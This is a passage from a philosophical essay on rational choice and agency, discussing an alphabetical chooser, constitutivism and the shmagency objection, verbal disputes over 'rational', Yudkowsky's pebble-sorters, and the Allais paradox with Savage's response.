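The two systems also respond differently to an obstacle. We lock the Amber ticket in a drawer and offer each system the options "Open the drawer", "Take the key from the hook" and "Wait". The collector takes the key. The chooser tries to open the drawer, fails, and tries again every time we offer it the same three options.

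The collector has a strange goal but ordinary means-end reasoning, which is choosing an action because one expects it to bring about something one wants. People can therefore argue with it. Someone could point out that the key on the hook fits a different drawer, or that an Aardvark ticket goes on sale on Thursday, and the collector would change its plans if it believed her. It could even use Ruth's method of calculation. Suppose it scores a hundred labels from 100 for the earliest down to 1 for the last. It can have the fortieth label for certain, or toss a coin for the first label or the last:

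Certain ticket: 61
Coin toss: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5

It takes the certain ticket, and Ruth could check its arithmetic.

The collector need not disagree with Ruth about rationality. Both judge an option by how well it serves their aims, but they have different aims. The collector and the alphabetical chooser each take Amber, but the collector does not hold a rival theory of rational choice, because it shares Ruth's standard. The chooser probably doesn't hold one either, because it has no standard.

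A fair test under the causal definition has to give the system some way of finding out about new payoffs. Ruth, for example, will not respond to them if nobody tells her. The result can also depend on how long we wait. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which is usually the sea on a dark beach, but on a beach with streetlights many crawl inland. A hatchling going the wrong way does not work out its mistake, but over many generations the turtles on that beach might evolve a different response.

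We also have to decide where the system ends. A librarian who uses an alphabetical sorting machine to save time will replace it when it stops doing so. The librarian and her machine together adapt to changed effects, though the machine alone doesn't. Yudkowsky's parent, who made herself alphabetise for an hour to save her daughter, would fail the test during that hour but pass it the day before, which seems enough to call her an agent.

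### A utility function for anything

The alphabetical chooser maximises a utility function that gives the highest number to the earliest label. This is no evidence that it has a goal or is an agent, because we can write a utility function for any behaviour, even a rock's. If a rock lies still all day, it maximises a function that assigns 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. If it rolls downhill at noon, it maximises a function that assigns 1 to lying still until noon and then rolling, and 0 to everything else.

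The causal test avoids this problem if we fix the function before we run the test. If we suppose the chooser values owning tickets with early labels, we should expect it to press Violet after the rewiring. It presses Amber, so we were wrong about what it values. If we instead write the function afterwards, we can make it fit any result, so it can't predict anything.

One utility function still fits the chooser's behavior after the rewiring. We could suppose that the chooser values pressing the alphabetically first label for its own sake, whatever the effects. Changing the effects would then give it no reason to press anything else, so its failure to adapt would not count against its being an agent.

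Some people value acts in roughly this way. A woman who has promised to return a book on Friday may return it even if the owner has lost interest in it and she would like to keep it. But if the bridge is closed, she will take another road, and if she learns that the post is unreliable, she will deliver the book by hand. She disregards the consequences of keeping her promise but considers the consequences of each step towards keeping it. The alphabetical chooser doesn't adjust its steps to their consequences, so it keeps pulling at the locked drawer. We could say that it loves pressing early labels, but that would be like Dennett's example of attributing desires to a lectern.

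### Ends and the means to them

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that means-end reasoning matters so much because to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means to it. Suppose a man says he intends to catch the nine o'clock train and knows he must leave home by half past eight. Nothing prevents him from leaving and he has not changed his mind, yet at nine he is still in his armchair, untroubled. We may call him weak-willed if this happens once, but if it happens with every intention he claims to have, we will start to doubt that he intends anything. On Korsgaard's view, someone never guided by this principle would have wishes and movements but no ends, and his movements would not be actions.

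If Korsgaard is right, the alphabetical chooser has no ends, so it does not act. Calling it irrational would make no more sense than accusing someone dusting a chessboard of making an illegal move. This makes it different from the man who misses one train, who does have an end but reasons badly about the means to it.

Korsgaard's standard is stricter than the causal one. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, says that on her view and that of the philosopher David Velleman, squirrels never act for a reason. Yet a squirrel easily passes the causal test, since it will go to a different feeder if we move the nuts there. It also does well by Dennett's test, because we predict its behavior far better by supposing that it wants nuts than by studying its muscles. Davidson would probably side with Korsgaard and Velleman, because he ties complex beliefs closely to speech. Silverstein admits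 that the point about squirrels is controversial, and that some philosophers think a desire and a suitable belief are enough for acting for a reason.

The tests therefore give different results for animals, and no doubt for simple learning machines too. Their results are mostly the same for the alphabetical chooser, which looks like an agent only if we apply the principle of charity as generously as possible. Where the results differ, the stricter standard seems the better guide to disagreement about rationality, because a squirrel that competes with Ruth for the walnuts on her table does not think she is wrong about how to choose.

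### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Velleman are both constitutivists, which means they think some norms have authority over us because being subject to them is part of being an agent. They disagree about what agency involves. Korsgaard understands action as a way of constituting oneself, while Velleman thinks it aims at intelligibility. Constitutivism is attractive because it promises to end a regress. When we ask why we should follow a norm, the answer usually appeals to another norm, but a norm that comes with agency itself needs no further norm to support it.

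In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch objected that the norms of agency matter to someone only if he has a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivists cannot get that reason out of agency itself. Similarly, the rules of chess matter to a player only if she has a reason to play. If she is playing in a building that is about to collapse, advancing her rook may be the correct move, but she should leave. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist thinks essential to agency. The shmagent invites Korsgaard to classify him however she likes, and asks why he should be an agent.

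If the objection works, Ruth gains less than she might have hoped by showing that the alphabetical chooser is not an agent, because someone could still ask why anyone should be an agent in her sense.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency includes every other enterprise, so playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take up draughts are all exercises of agency. Second, nobody can step outside agency to ask whether it is worthwhile, as a chess player can with chess, because asking for and weighing reasons is already exercising agency.

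Enoch anticipated something like this and suggested that the shmagent might play the game of agency half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero compares such a shmagent to someone who moves chess pieces because a gunman is forcing her to. She may make excellent moves, but she isn't really playing chess, since she would make an illegal move as soon as it served her purpose. She is still pretending intentionally, and for an obvious reason. Pretending in this way already takes agency, so the shmagent can't pretend to be an agent without being one, even though she can pretend to play chess without playing it.

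Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, because people escape it every night when they fall asleep. They can't escape it deliberately without doing something, such as taking a pill, but he argues that this doesn't make it inescapable. Similarly, he can't leave his office without first doing something in it, but he can still leave.

He builds instead on Velleman's distinction between an agent who asks whether to remain an agent and a non-agent who asks whether to become one. The agent's question is ordinary. A patient asks it when she chooses between a general and a local anaesthetic, and so does a prisoner who considers knocking himself out so that nobody can torture him for information. They weigh their reasons as usual, and sometimes they should conclude that it is best to stop being agents for a while. This doesn't weaken the authority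 of the norms of agency. Similarly, even if all action aimed at pleasure, people might get more pleasure by not always pursuing it.

Silverstein argues that a non-agent's question, by contrast, makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. He becomes an agent again each morning when he wakes up, but he does not wake up for a reason, because he cannot do anything for a reason while he is asleep. Inventing the word "shmaction" does not help, just as saying that rocks perform "ractions" would not give a rock any reason to perform one.

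Enoch returned to the subject in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), with a fuller comparison to scepticism about knowledge. He complains that his critics treat the sceptic as a real opponent who can be defeated by showing that she has no position to argue from. In his view, the sceptic only dramatises a problem that our own commitments raise. He imagines someone who writes a paper arguing that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. Her position is awkward, but people who write papers still have to answer her argument. As Silverstein reports, Enoch also thinks that "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" is intelligible on its face. Silverstein replies that it sounds intelligible because we imagine an agent asking it.

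The comparison with the paper is not quite fair to the constitutivists. The paper's writer argues that papers are corrupting, but Enoch has not argued that anything is wrong with agency. He has asked for a justification and claimed that constitutivists cannot provide one. Still, Ferrero concedes that his strategy disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting her. He can show that nobody could raise the shmagent's challenge without being an agent, but that does not show that agents are right to choose as they do.

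### Whether the chooser could ask

The alphabetical chooser could produce Enoch's question. If its options are "Ask why anyone should be an agent" and "Press the button", it asks. Ruth might reply that agents are harder to swindle. The chooser would then take the alphabetically first option on its next menu, as it would have done whatever she said.

Ferrero says that something truly indifferent to the standards of agency might happen to make exactly the sounds Enoch's shmagent makes. He thinks this would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot taught to recite a "shmagency mantra" would. The chooser is like the parrot, because asking a question in earnest requires being ready to treat some replies as better answers than others, and the chooser would treat them all alike.

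The label collector could seriously ask whether to go on being an agent. Suppose a benefactor promises an Aardvark ticket to any system that permanently gives up means-end reasoning and sorts labels instead. The collector might well decide to turn itself into an alphabetical chooser. It would have a good reason to do so, but afterwards it would no longer act for reasons. It would still be an agent while it was asking the question, like the patient who asks about the anaesthetic.

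Ruth can also ask whether to choose alphabetically from now on. If she does, she will decide against it, because it would soon make her poor. A follower of Enoch will point out that she has used her own standard to defend that standard. This is true, and the constitutivists have not given her a way to avoid it. But the alphabetical chooser has not put forward a competing standard for her to answer. Only an agent who believed that alphabetical order makes an option rational, and who could tell her so, would do that.

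## Speakers who call the alphabetically first option "rational"

Yudkowsky asks how we could resolve our dispute with the alphabetical chooser over what is "rational", and answers that the word has a "conflated and confusing sense" in that dispute. This is an odd claim about the chooser, which never uses the word, but it is more plausible about people who call the alphabetically first option "rational".

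Suppose Ruth visits two communities of such people, the Namers and the Followers. Both speak English, and both call only the alphabetically first option "rational". A clerk in each community gives every option an official name, so nobody can change the alphabetical order by rewording an option.

The Namers use "rational" to mean "alphabetically first", and their children learn the word along with "first" and "last". A Namer offered Amber and Violet calls Amber rational, calculates that Violet is worth four times as much on average, and buys Violet.

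The Followers do whatever they judge to be rational. They may debate for an hour whether "St" counts as "Saint", or whether to ignore "The" at the start of a name. Once they settle the order, they carry out the decision with ordinary skill. If the Amber counter is shut, they find out when it opens, which the alphabetical chooser could not do. They understand Ruth's multiplication and accept the result, but think it has no more bearing on what to buy than the colour of the tickets. A Follower who weakens and buys Violet is ashamed of himself. If a stranger asks him which ticket to buy, he recommends Amber.

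### Banning the word

William James told a story about people arguing over whether a man who circles a tree goes round a squirrel that keeps the trunk between them. They agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, so once someone distinguishes two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers uses the story to introduce a test that does not require defining the disputed word. We ban the word and its synonyms, then check whether the parties still disagree about some sentence in the remaining vocabulary as part of their original dispute. If they do, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. People arguing over whether someone is a murderer can usually still disagree about who held the knife, but a dispute over whether Pluto is a planet may leave nothing else to disagree about.

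Ruth can try the test on both communities.

| Sentence | Ruth | A Namer | A Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amber is rational." | no | yes | yes |
| "Amber comes first in the alphabet." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Violet has the higher expected utility." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Amber is the ticket to buy." | no | no | yes |

Once they stop using the word "rational", Ruth and the Namer agree about everything. If the Namer insists that a question remains about which option is really rational, Chalmers would reply that it can only be a question about how people use the word. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over, and Ruth and the Namer can do that without losing anything.

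Ruth and the Follower still disagree about which ticket to buy. To check that this is part of their original dispute, Chalmers suggests asking, roughly, whether settling the disagreement about tickets either way would also settle the original dispute. It would, because Ruth would start calling Amber rational if she came to think it was the ticket to buy, and the Follower would stop if he came to think it was not. The Namer already agrees with Ruth about what to buy but still calls Amber rational.

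But "the ticket to buy" may be too close in meaning to "rational" to be allowed. If Ruth also bans that phrase, "should", "wise" and "a good reason", she and the Follower may be unable to state any disagreement. Chalmers expects this to happen with the most basic words. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist could agree about every non-moral feature of an act and still disagree about whether it was right, but they could not state that disagreement without moral words. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion. It does not show whether the dispute was verbal or substantive, so we need other evidence.

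Besides what the Followers say, we have evidence from what they do and how they regard it. If Ruth and a Follower each had enough money for one ticket and were forbidden to speak, they would still buy different tickets. The river and the canoeist also went different ways, but the Follower has a plan for anyone in his position and criticises anyone who departs from it, including himself. Ruth and the Follower therefore seem to disagree in plan even when we set aside their words.

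Yudkowsky's remarks about another dispute support the same conclusion. He says the split between causal and evidential decision theorists is more than a verbal disagreement because each camp uses a different algorithm to choose. The Followers and Ruth also use different algorithms. He would presumably reply that the decision theorists are at least aiming at the same thing.

### Changing the subject

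The philosopher W. V. Quine made the best-known case that people like the Followers are talking about something else. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he imagined someone who applied all the usual laws of "and" to "or", and vice versa. Quine argued that we would conclude this person says "and" when he means "or", rather than credit him with a new logic. He thought the same of anyone who tries to reject a law of classical logic, a position that *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* (2020) sums up as "deny the doctrine and change the subject".

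Ruth could likewise translate the Followers' "rational" as "alphabetically first". Everything they say with the word would then be true, and she would not have to attribute a bizarre mistake to them, as Davidson's principle of charity recommends. This translation is perfect for the Namers, but it doesn't explain why a Follower who has just worked out which name comes first goes to buy that ticket, or why he is ashamed if he buys the other one.

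Quine's argument also works best for principles so obvious that we would sooner doubt our translation than believe that anyone rejects them. But many sensible people reject the rule of maximising expected utility, and nobody thinks they have misunderstood the word "rational". A weaker principle, that consequences count for something, may be obvious enough. Even then, the argument is hard to square with Quine's earlier denial that any statement is true solely because of what its words mean. *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* reports that many of his readers thought he was backsliding. If his earlier view was right, there may be no sharp line between a community that has changed the meaning of "rational" and one that has changed its mind about what is rational.

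Yudkowsky's most developed example of a change of subject is the parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), which describes a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles. A great leader once built a heap of 91, which his admirers copied for centuries until the educated came to reject it (91 is 7 × 13). Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, which multiply to 1,957, and even his own side conceded.

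The sorters really disagree with one another, because they are all trying to identify the same property, although none of them can define it. The philosopher's two heaps were therefore a good argument. Yudkowsky holds that the sorters have no such disagreement with us. He calls their senses of right and wrong "p-right" and "p-wrong". We can agree that a heap of 91 is p-wrong, and they can agree that sorting pebbles is not right in our sense. If he is correct, we differ from them in what we care about, and neither side is mistaken about the other's subject.

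This seems true of heaps but less clearly true of reasons. In the parable, the sorters hold that "the only justified reason to eat was to sort pebbles". If "justified reason" is a fair translation, they are answering the question of why anyone should eat, and their answer differs from ours. Yudkowsky could say that the narrator uses the phrase only for convenience and that the sorters really have p-justified p-reasons. But he would then need grounds for preferring that translation, and the strangeness of their answer is not enough.

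*[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, an online discussion of another of Yudkowsky's posts, contains a blunter objection. Yudkowsky had written that a machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises pencils do not disagree about anything, because they are just different optimisation processes. A commenter replies that they surely disagree about what to optimise. This is fair if each machine has a view about what anyone should make. But a machine that merely turns out paperclips has no more of a view than a river does, so it cannot disagree with the pencil machine.

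The sorters also differ from the Followers in how they choose. They join in their world economy to sort pebbles efficiently, so they choose means to an end much as Ruth does. Like the label collector, they have a strange goal but a familiar standard of rational choice. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the sorters do not disagree with us about what is right, the Followers, who reject Ruth's way of choosing, may still disagree with her about what is rational.

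### Giving the word the same job

Other philosophers would translate the Followers' "rational" as our "rational" because of how the Followers use it. The main example comes from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who in the early 1990s adapted a story by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet like ours except that the stuff its inhabitants call "water" is not H₂O. An inhabitant who says "Water is not H₂O" does not contradict us, because she is talking about the stuff on her own planet.

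On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, the inhabitants use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame each other. But suppose that consequences ultimately govern our use of these words, while theirs follows the principles of some duty-based theory. On one realist account of meaning, a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use in this way, so the two planets would be talking about different properties and would not disagree. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result. Visitors from Earth would take the inhabitants to have different moral views, and would start arguing with them. (They meant this as an objection to that form of moral realism, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers have also invoked moral disagreement in support of realism.)

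By this reasoning, the Namers' "rational" differs in meaning from ours, like "water" on Putnam's Twin Earth, while the Followers' "rational" means the same as ours, like "right" on Moral Twin Earth. Gibbard's theory implies the same and explains why. In his view, concluding that something is the thing to do is, roughly, planning to do it. The Followers reach such conclusions, so they have the concept, whatever they apply it to.

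Chalmers also gives this side some support. He thinks charity is a good guide to the meaning of words such as "go round", which get their meaning from their connections with other words, but a poor guide to the few basic concepts that we cannot explain in simpler terms. If one community says that only humans are conscious and another says that flies are, charity suggests that they mean different things by "conscious", but they may simply disagree. If the "ought" of rational choice is one of these basic concepts, the Followers could share it with Ruth and be wrong about nearly every case.

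There is reason to hesitate before concluding that these speakers disagree with us about rationality. The inhabitants of Horgan and Timmons's two planets appeal to considerations that we already recognise as moral, and our confidence that they disagree with us may come as much from this as from the role their words play. It is much harder to understand "It comes first in the alphabet" as someone's reason for buying a ticket.

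The other reason is that the Followers' word matches ours only when we apply it to choices, and we also call beliefs rational. If the Followers always believed the alphabetically first of two hypotheses, they would always believe "The counter is closed" over "The counter is open" and would never buy anything. They must therefore judge beliefs by evidence, as we do, and use some other word for beliefs that the evidence supports. Perhaps the best translation of their "rational" is "to be done".

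That is enough for a disagreement with Ruth about what to do, but it may not be enough for one about rationality if being rational requires more than doing the thing to be done. Buba and Kiki could also have conflicting plans for their evening without disagreeing about the meaning of any word, so conflicting plans don't show whether Ruth and the Followers mean the same thing by "rational".

### Fighting over the word

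David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can have a real disagreement even when they use a word in different senses. One of their examples is a dispute over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both parties know that he was a horse and how fast he ran, and they may mean different things by "athlete". But they disagree about how to use the word, which matters to them because people honour athletes. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

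Chalmers agrees that some disputes over words are worth having. Whether an act counts as "torture" can greatly affect how people respond to it, and the meaning of a word in a contract can determine who gets paid. He borrows the philosopher C. S. Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what a word ought to mean, and thinks the astronomers' dispute about Pluto is best understood as one of these questions.

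Ruth and the Namers could have a dispute of this kind if they founded a bank together and its charter required "rational investments". Ruth would want the charter to follow her usage. The Namers would see the danger as soon as she explained it, and a lawyer could quickly settle the matter. The Followers would resist, because changing what they call "rational" would change what they all do.

Suppose Ruth nevertheless persuades the Followers to say "alphabetical" where they used to say "rational", and to keep "rational" for options with the highest expected utility. They may start obeying the word "alphabetical" instead and go on buying Amber, which leaves everything Ruth objected to in place. Or they may go on obeying the word "rational" and start buying Violet. Ruth would then get her way, but by exploiting a name, much as Yudkowsky does when he gets the alphabetical chooser to adopt "Abby's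 decision theory". Neither outcome suggests that Ruth and the Followers were arguing mainly about the word. Plunkett and Sundell's account fits better if the Followers change their usage because they have come to think that consequences deserve the authority they used to give the alphabet, but in that case they were persuaded by the argument about what deserves authority.

### Asking which concept to use

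Suppose the two words play the same role but stand for different things. Ruth's "rational" is true of the option with the highest expected utility, and the Followers' is true of the alphabetically first option. When Ruth says "Violet is rational" and a Follower says "Amber is rational", both statements are true. The philosopher Matti Eklund examines cases of this kind in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) and finds a difficulty that the other accounts tend to obscure.

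Although each community is right by its own concept, Ruth may feel that there is a further question about which concept people should use when they choose. But "should" is one of the words at issue. If it has Ruth's usual sense, the answer is probably her concept, since people who choose by consequences will on the whole get better consequences. If it has the Followers' sense, the answer depends on the names of the two standards, as it did for the alphabetical chooser. Both answers rely on one community's sense of "should", but Ruth wanted to ask a question that relied on neither.

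She could try introducing a third word. A commenter in the online discussion *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality* does this for the pebble-sorters, suggesting that besides what is right for humans ("h-right") and what is right for the sorters ("p-right"), there might be something objectively right ("o-right"). The commenter admits they would rather stay h-right and not know what is o-right, and adds that the sorters would feel the same way, since for them changing to the objective morality would be p-wrong. The new word therefore doesn't give her the neutral question, because it only adds another standard, and anybody can ask for a reason to follow it.

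Eklund is especially interested in what this means for someone who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Such a person needs the further question to be real, but seems unable to state it. She might say that the question is real but no language can express it, though it is hard to see how she could then know what she was asking. She might instead deny that the case is possible. Perhaps any word with the same role as "rational" must stand for the same property in every community, just as any word used in inferences exactly as we use "and" must mean "and". One of the two communities would then be wrong. This reply is more promising, but she would need to explain how a word's role alone could determine which property it stands for, and why that property would be Ruth's and not the Followers'.

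Another answer, suggested by Gibbard's account, is that Ruth can ask what to go by and answer the question by settling on a plan. She doesn't need a neutral "should" for this, any more than she needs one to decide what to have for lunch. But a Follower can ask and answer in the same way. Ruth cannot ask the question without already having some standard.

### Whether this is relativism

A critic may object that saying Ruth and the Followers have different concepts is just relativism about rationality. The critic reasons that if they do not disagree, then choosing alphabetically is rational for the Followers, maximising is rational for Ruth, and neither is wrong.

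The complaint conflates two views. Suppose one surveyor says that Everest is the highest mountain and another says that Mauna Kea is. If the first measures from sea level and the second from the mountain's base on the ocean floor, both are correct, because they have answered different questions. Each can accept the other's figure, and no truth about mountains varies from one surveyor to another. A relativist of MacFarlane's kind holds instead that the truth of a single judgment depends on who is assessing it.

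Yudkowsky rejects the charge of relativism on much the same ground. A heap of 91 is p-wrong whoever is looking at it, and cruelty is wrong even if a pebble-sorter commits it. Similarly, Ruth can say that buying Amber is irrational when a Follower does it. She does not have to add "for me", since the meaning of "irrational" is already fixed in her language. The Followers can say the same about her in theirs. The two positions are symmetrical, as a critic will point out, but this does not by itself show that the two ways of choosing are equally good. That would take a further argument, which would have to use "good" in a sense given to it by one side or the other.

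So the reply answers the charge, and nothing more needs to be said about the Namers. It is less satisfying for the Followers. The surveyors can leave with two correct answers, but if Ruth and a Follower jointly inherit just enough money for one ticket, they have to buy either Amber or Violet. Whatever each of them means by "rational", they are both trying to work out which one to buy.

Ruth can argue with the Follower only about which ticket comes first alphabetically. If the clerk has overlooked a ticket called Acorn, she can tell the Follower, and he will thank her. She can also correct his spelling. But he considers money irrelevant to the choice, and as long as the alphabet is his only standard for choosing, she has no other way to persuade him. She would have a better chance with someone who followed the alphabet but also held a principle that conflicted with it.

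## Choosers who hold conflicting principles

When Abby has exactly four options, she chooses the alphabetically first one. Yudkowsky attributes this habit to a bug in her brain, but to her the first option seems sensible and the rest seem absurd. She has stated this feeling as a principle, "alphabetical dominance", which matches her intuitions in every case she tries.

### The cost of a fourth lottery

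Suppose Abby can choose among three of the lotteries that the alphabetical chooser faced: the 8 per cent chance of $100 (worth $8), the 50 per cent chance of $1,000 (worth $500) and the 90 per cent chance of $10,000 (worth $9,000). She takes the third. Someone then adds the 10 per cent chance of $10 (worth $1). Abby doesn't want the new lottery, but she now has four options, so she takes the 8 per cent chance of $100, as the alphabetical chooser did in English. Her new choice is worth $8,992 less on average.

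This conflicts with Abby's other belief that an agent who chooses wisely should never do worse for having more options, since she can always leave a harmful option alone. That principle can fail when other people respond to the extra option. A shopkeeper who can open the safe, for example, is more worth robbing than one who can't. But nobody is responding to Abby's options. She is more like a dieter who does better without biscuits in the house because she chooses badly when they are there.

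Abby can discover this herself by comparing her present procedure with one that takes the 90 per cent lottery. She is comparing only two things, so alphabetical dominance doesn't apply, and she works out that the second procedure would make her much richer. Yudkowsky finds nothing paradoxical in this, because no law requires a decision procedure to prefer whichever procedure agrees with its own choices, and a flawed procedure can repair itself if enough of it is sound.

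The repair may be incomplete. Abby might accept that it is better to be someone who takes the 90 per cent lottery and still think the choice irrational because it feels absurd. Yudkowsky says she would then have mastered her reasons but not her intuitions. He compares her with physics students, who have to learn that space is curved although human intuition treats it as flat.

He also considers a cruder approach, which is to offer Abby four hypothetical options: instantly destroying the human species, receiving $100, receiving $1,000, and solving all of humanity's major problems. The first option comes first alphabetically because it begins with "Instantly". Abby might reluctantly call it the rational choice, but she would be strongly tempted to do something irrational because she cares about consequences, even though her rule disregards them. The alphabetical chooser would feel no such temptation.

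### Two procedures, or four, or five

Suppose Ruth asks Abby which procedure would be wisest for the four lotteries. Abby thinks of four procedures, one for each lottery, and recommends the alphabetically first, which takes the 8 per cent chance. She was supposed to correct her fault by choosing a better procedure, but she repeats it when she chooses the procedure.

(The wording matters here too. Yudkowsky calls her choice "An algorithm that chooses an eight percent chance at $100". If Abby worded the other three the same way, the one that chooses "a fifty percent chance" would come first, because "a" comes before "an". His example works if we leave out the articles.)

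Ruth can avoid the problem by changing the number of procedures she offers. She could offer only Abby's present procedure and the same procedure without alphabetical dominance, or she could add a fifth, silly one that picks whichever lottery has the longest description. Either way, Abby weighs the consequences and rejects alphabetical dominance.

If Abby wonders whether she ought to compare four procedures when she reflects, Ruth can ask her to choose between a habit of comparing two and a habit of comparing four. Abby will weigh this properly because it is a choice between two things. She might insist on considering four habits, of comparing two, three, four or five procedures at a time. Even then she would escape her rule, because "five" happens to come first alphabetically in English and the rule doesn't apply to five procedures.

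Yudkowsky counts Ruth's approach as argument, and he seems right, even though she has to choose the conditions under which Abby will listen. A critic may say that Ruth is only exploiting a quirk, like someone who renames a ticket to get the alphabetical chooser to take it. She picks the number of options that will produce the answer she wants, and a defender of alphabetical dominance could get the opposite answer by picking four. But if Ruth offers two procedures and misstates what one of them would earn, Abby can catch the mistake and change her answer. If the defender offers four, a mistake about earnings makes no difference to her answer.

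### Letting the fault spread

Yudkowsky contrasts Abby with a system that always alphabetises, but he doesn't discuss the cases in between. The following steps, which are not his, extend Abby's fault from menus of four to menus of three or more, and then to every menu. They use his lotteries and a fifth, a 20 per cent chance of $20, worth $4.

| Abby alphabetises with | 50% and 90% lotteries | 8% added | 10% added | 20% added | Where she still weighs consequences |
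|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly four options | $9,000 | $9,000 | $8 | $9,000 | every menu except those of four |
| three or more options | $9,000 | $8 | $8 | $8 | pairs only |
| any number of options | $500 | $8 | $8 | $8 | nowhere |

The second Abby can no longer escape by considering five procedures, but Ruth can still reason with her by presenting options in pairs. Abby can compare the 50 per cent lottery with the 90 per cent one, then compare the better one with the next lottery, and so on. Finding the best of *n* options this way takes *n* − 1 comparisons, so four lotteries take three. Ruth can then ask her to choose between "Keep the rule" and "Drop the rule". Abby weighs the consequences and drops it, so it no longer affects her choices from menus of any size.

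The cure is more fragile than before. If this Abby thinks of a third option, "Decide tomorrow", she takes it, because "Decide" comes before "Drop" and "Keep" alphabetically. She will do the same tomorrow if she thinks of it again. Ruth has to keep every other option out of the conversation, which is hard because people can nearly always put off a decision.

The third Abby chooses alphabetically even when she has only two options, and her choices are more consistent than those of the other two. The original Abby changes her mind when a fourth lottery appears and changes it back when a fifth does. The second changes hers only when moving between two options and three. The third never goes back to a lottery she has passed over, so Ruth can't show her a pair of choices that conflict.

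Abby may still know what the lotteries are worth and care about the money. Adding the 8 per cent lottery to the first two takes her from $500 to $8, so if she still believes that more options shouldn't make her worse off, she can see that something is wrong. Ruth could make her regret her rule, but the wording of the options alone would determine whether she gave it up, as with the alphabetical chooser. If she also stops caring about money, she becomes the alphabetical chooser, and Ruth has nothing left to appeal to. Argument can change how Abby chooses only while weighing consequences still determines at least one of her choices about her own procedure.

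### Allais's two pairs of gambles

People also make choices that conflict with principles they accept. The best-known examples come from the economist Maurice Allais. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage discussed a version in which the first choice is between A and B and the second is between C and D.

A: $500,000 for certain
B: a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

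C: an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing
D: a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing

Many people take A and D. They would rather be certain of a fortune than risk getting nothing, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

No one who maximises expected utility can make both choices, however much or little she values the larger prize. Let *u* stand for the value she gives to each outcome, and set the value of getting nothing at zero. Preferring A to B means that

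*u*($500,000) > 0.10 × *u*($2,500,000) + 0.89 × *u*($500,000)

Subtracting 0.89 × *u*($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 × *u*($500,000) > 0.10 × *u*($2,500,000)

But preferring D to C means that

0.10 × *u*($2,500,000) > 0.11 × *u*($500,000)

These can't both be true. The first choice doesn't show that she is too cautious, and the second doesn't show that she is too bold. Either choice would be fine alongside a different one.

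The choices violate the independence axiom, one of the assumptions from which decision theorists derive the rule of maximising expected utility. The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) gives a homely example: if you prefer a dog to a cat, you should prefer an 11 per cent chance of a dog to an 11 per cent chance of a cat. More generally, if someone prefers *p* to *q*, she should still prefer *p* when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third lottery *r*:

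if *p* is better than *q*, then λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* is better than λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*

Here *p* is $500,000 for certain, *q* is a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, and λ is 0.11. The two mixtures are A and B if *r* is $500,000, and C and D if *r* is nothing. According to the axiom, *r* shouldn't matter, but people who choose A over B and D over C reverse their preference when *r* changes.

### How Savage changed his answer

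Savage had based his own theory partly on the sure-thing principle, a closely related form of independence. Under this principle, a chooser comparing two options should ignore any event in which they would turn out the same. When Allais put his gambles to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage chose A and D. He later redescribed the gambles as a lottery in which one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random.

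| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If one of the tickets from 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference whether he took A or B, or C or D. He therefore looked only at the first eleven tickets, where A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. Both choices came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He believed he had "corrected an error", although he still felt the attraction of his first answers.

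Savage had learned nothing new about the odds or the prizes. The table put two of his judgments side by side, much as Ruth does for Abby when she asks her to compare two procedures, but it did not settle which one he should give up. He could have restored consistency by switching from A to B, or by keeping both choices and rejecting the sure-thing principle. In *Allais's paradox*, a reprinted discussion of the gambles, Savage (2016) acknowledges that introspection about such cases suggests that the principle is an unsatisfactory standard. Because he had a theory to protect, he may have found it easier to distrust his choices than the principle.

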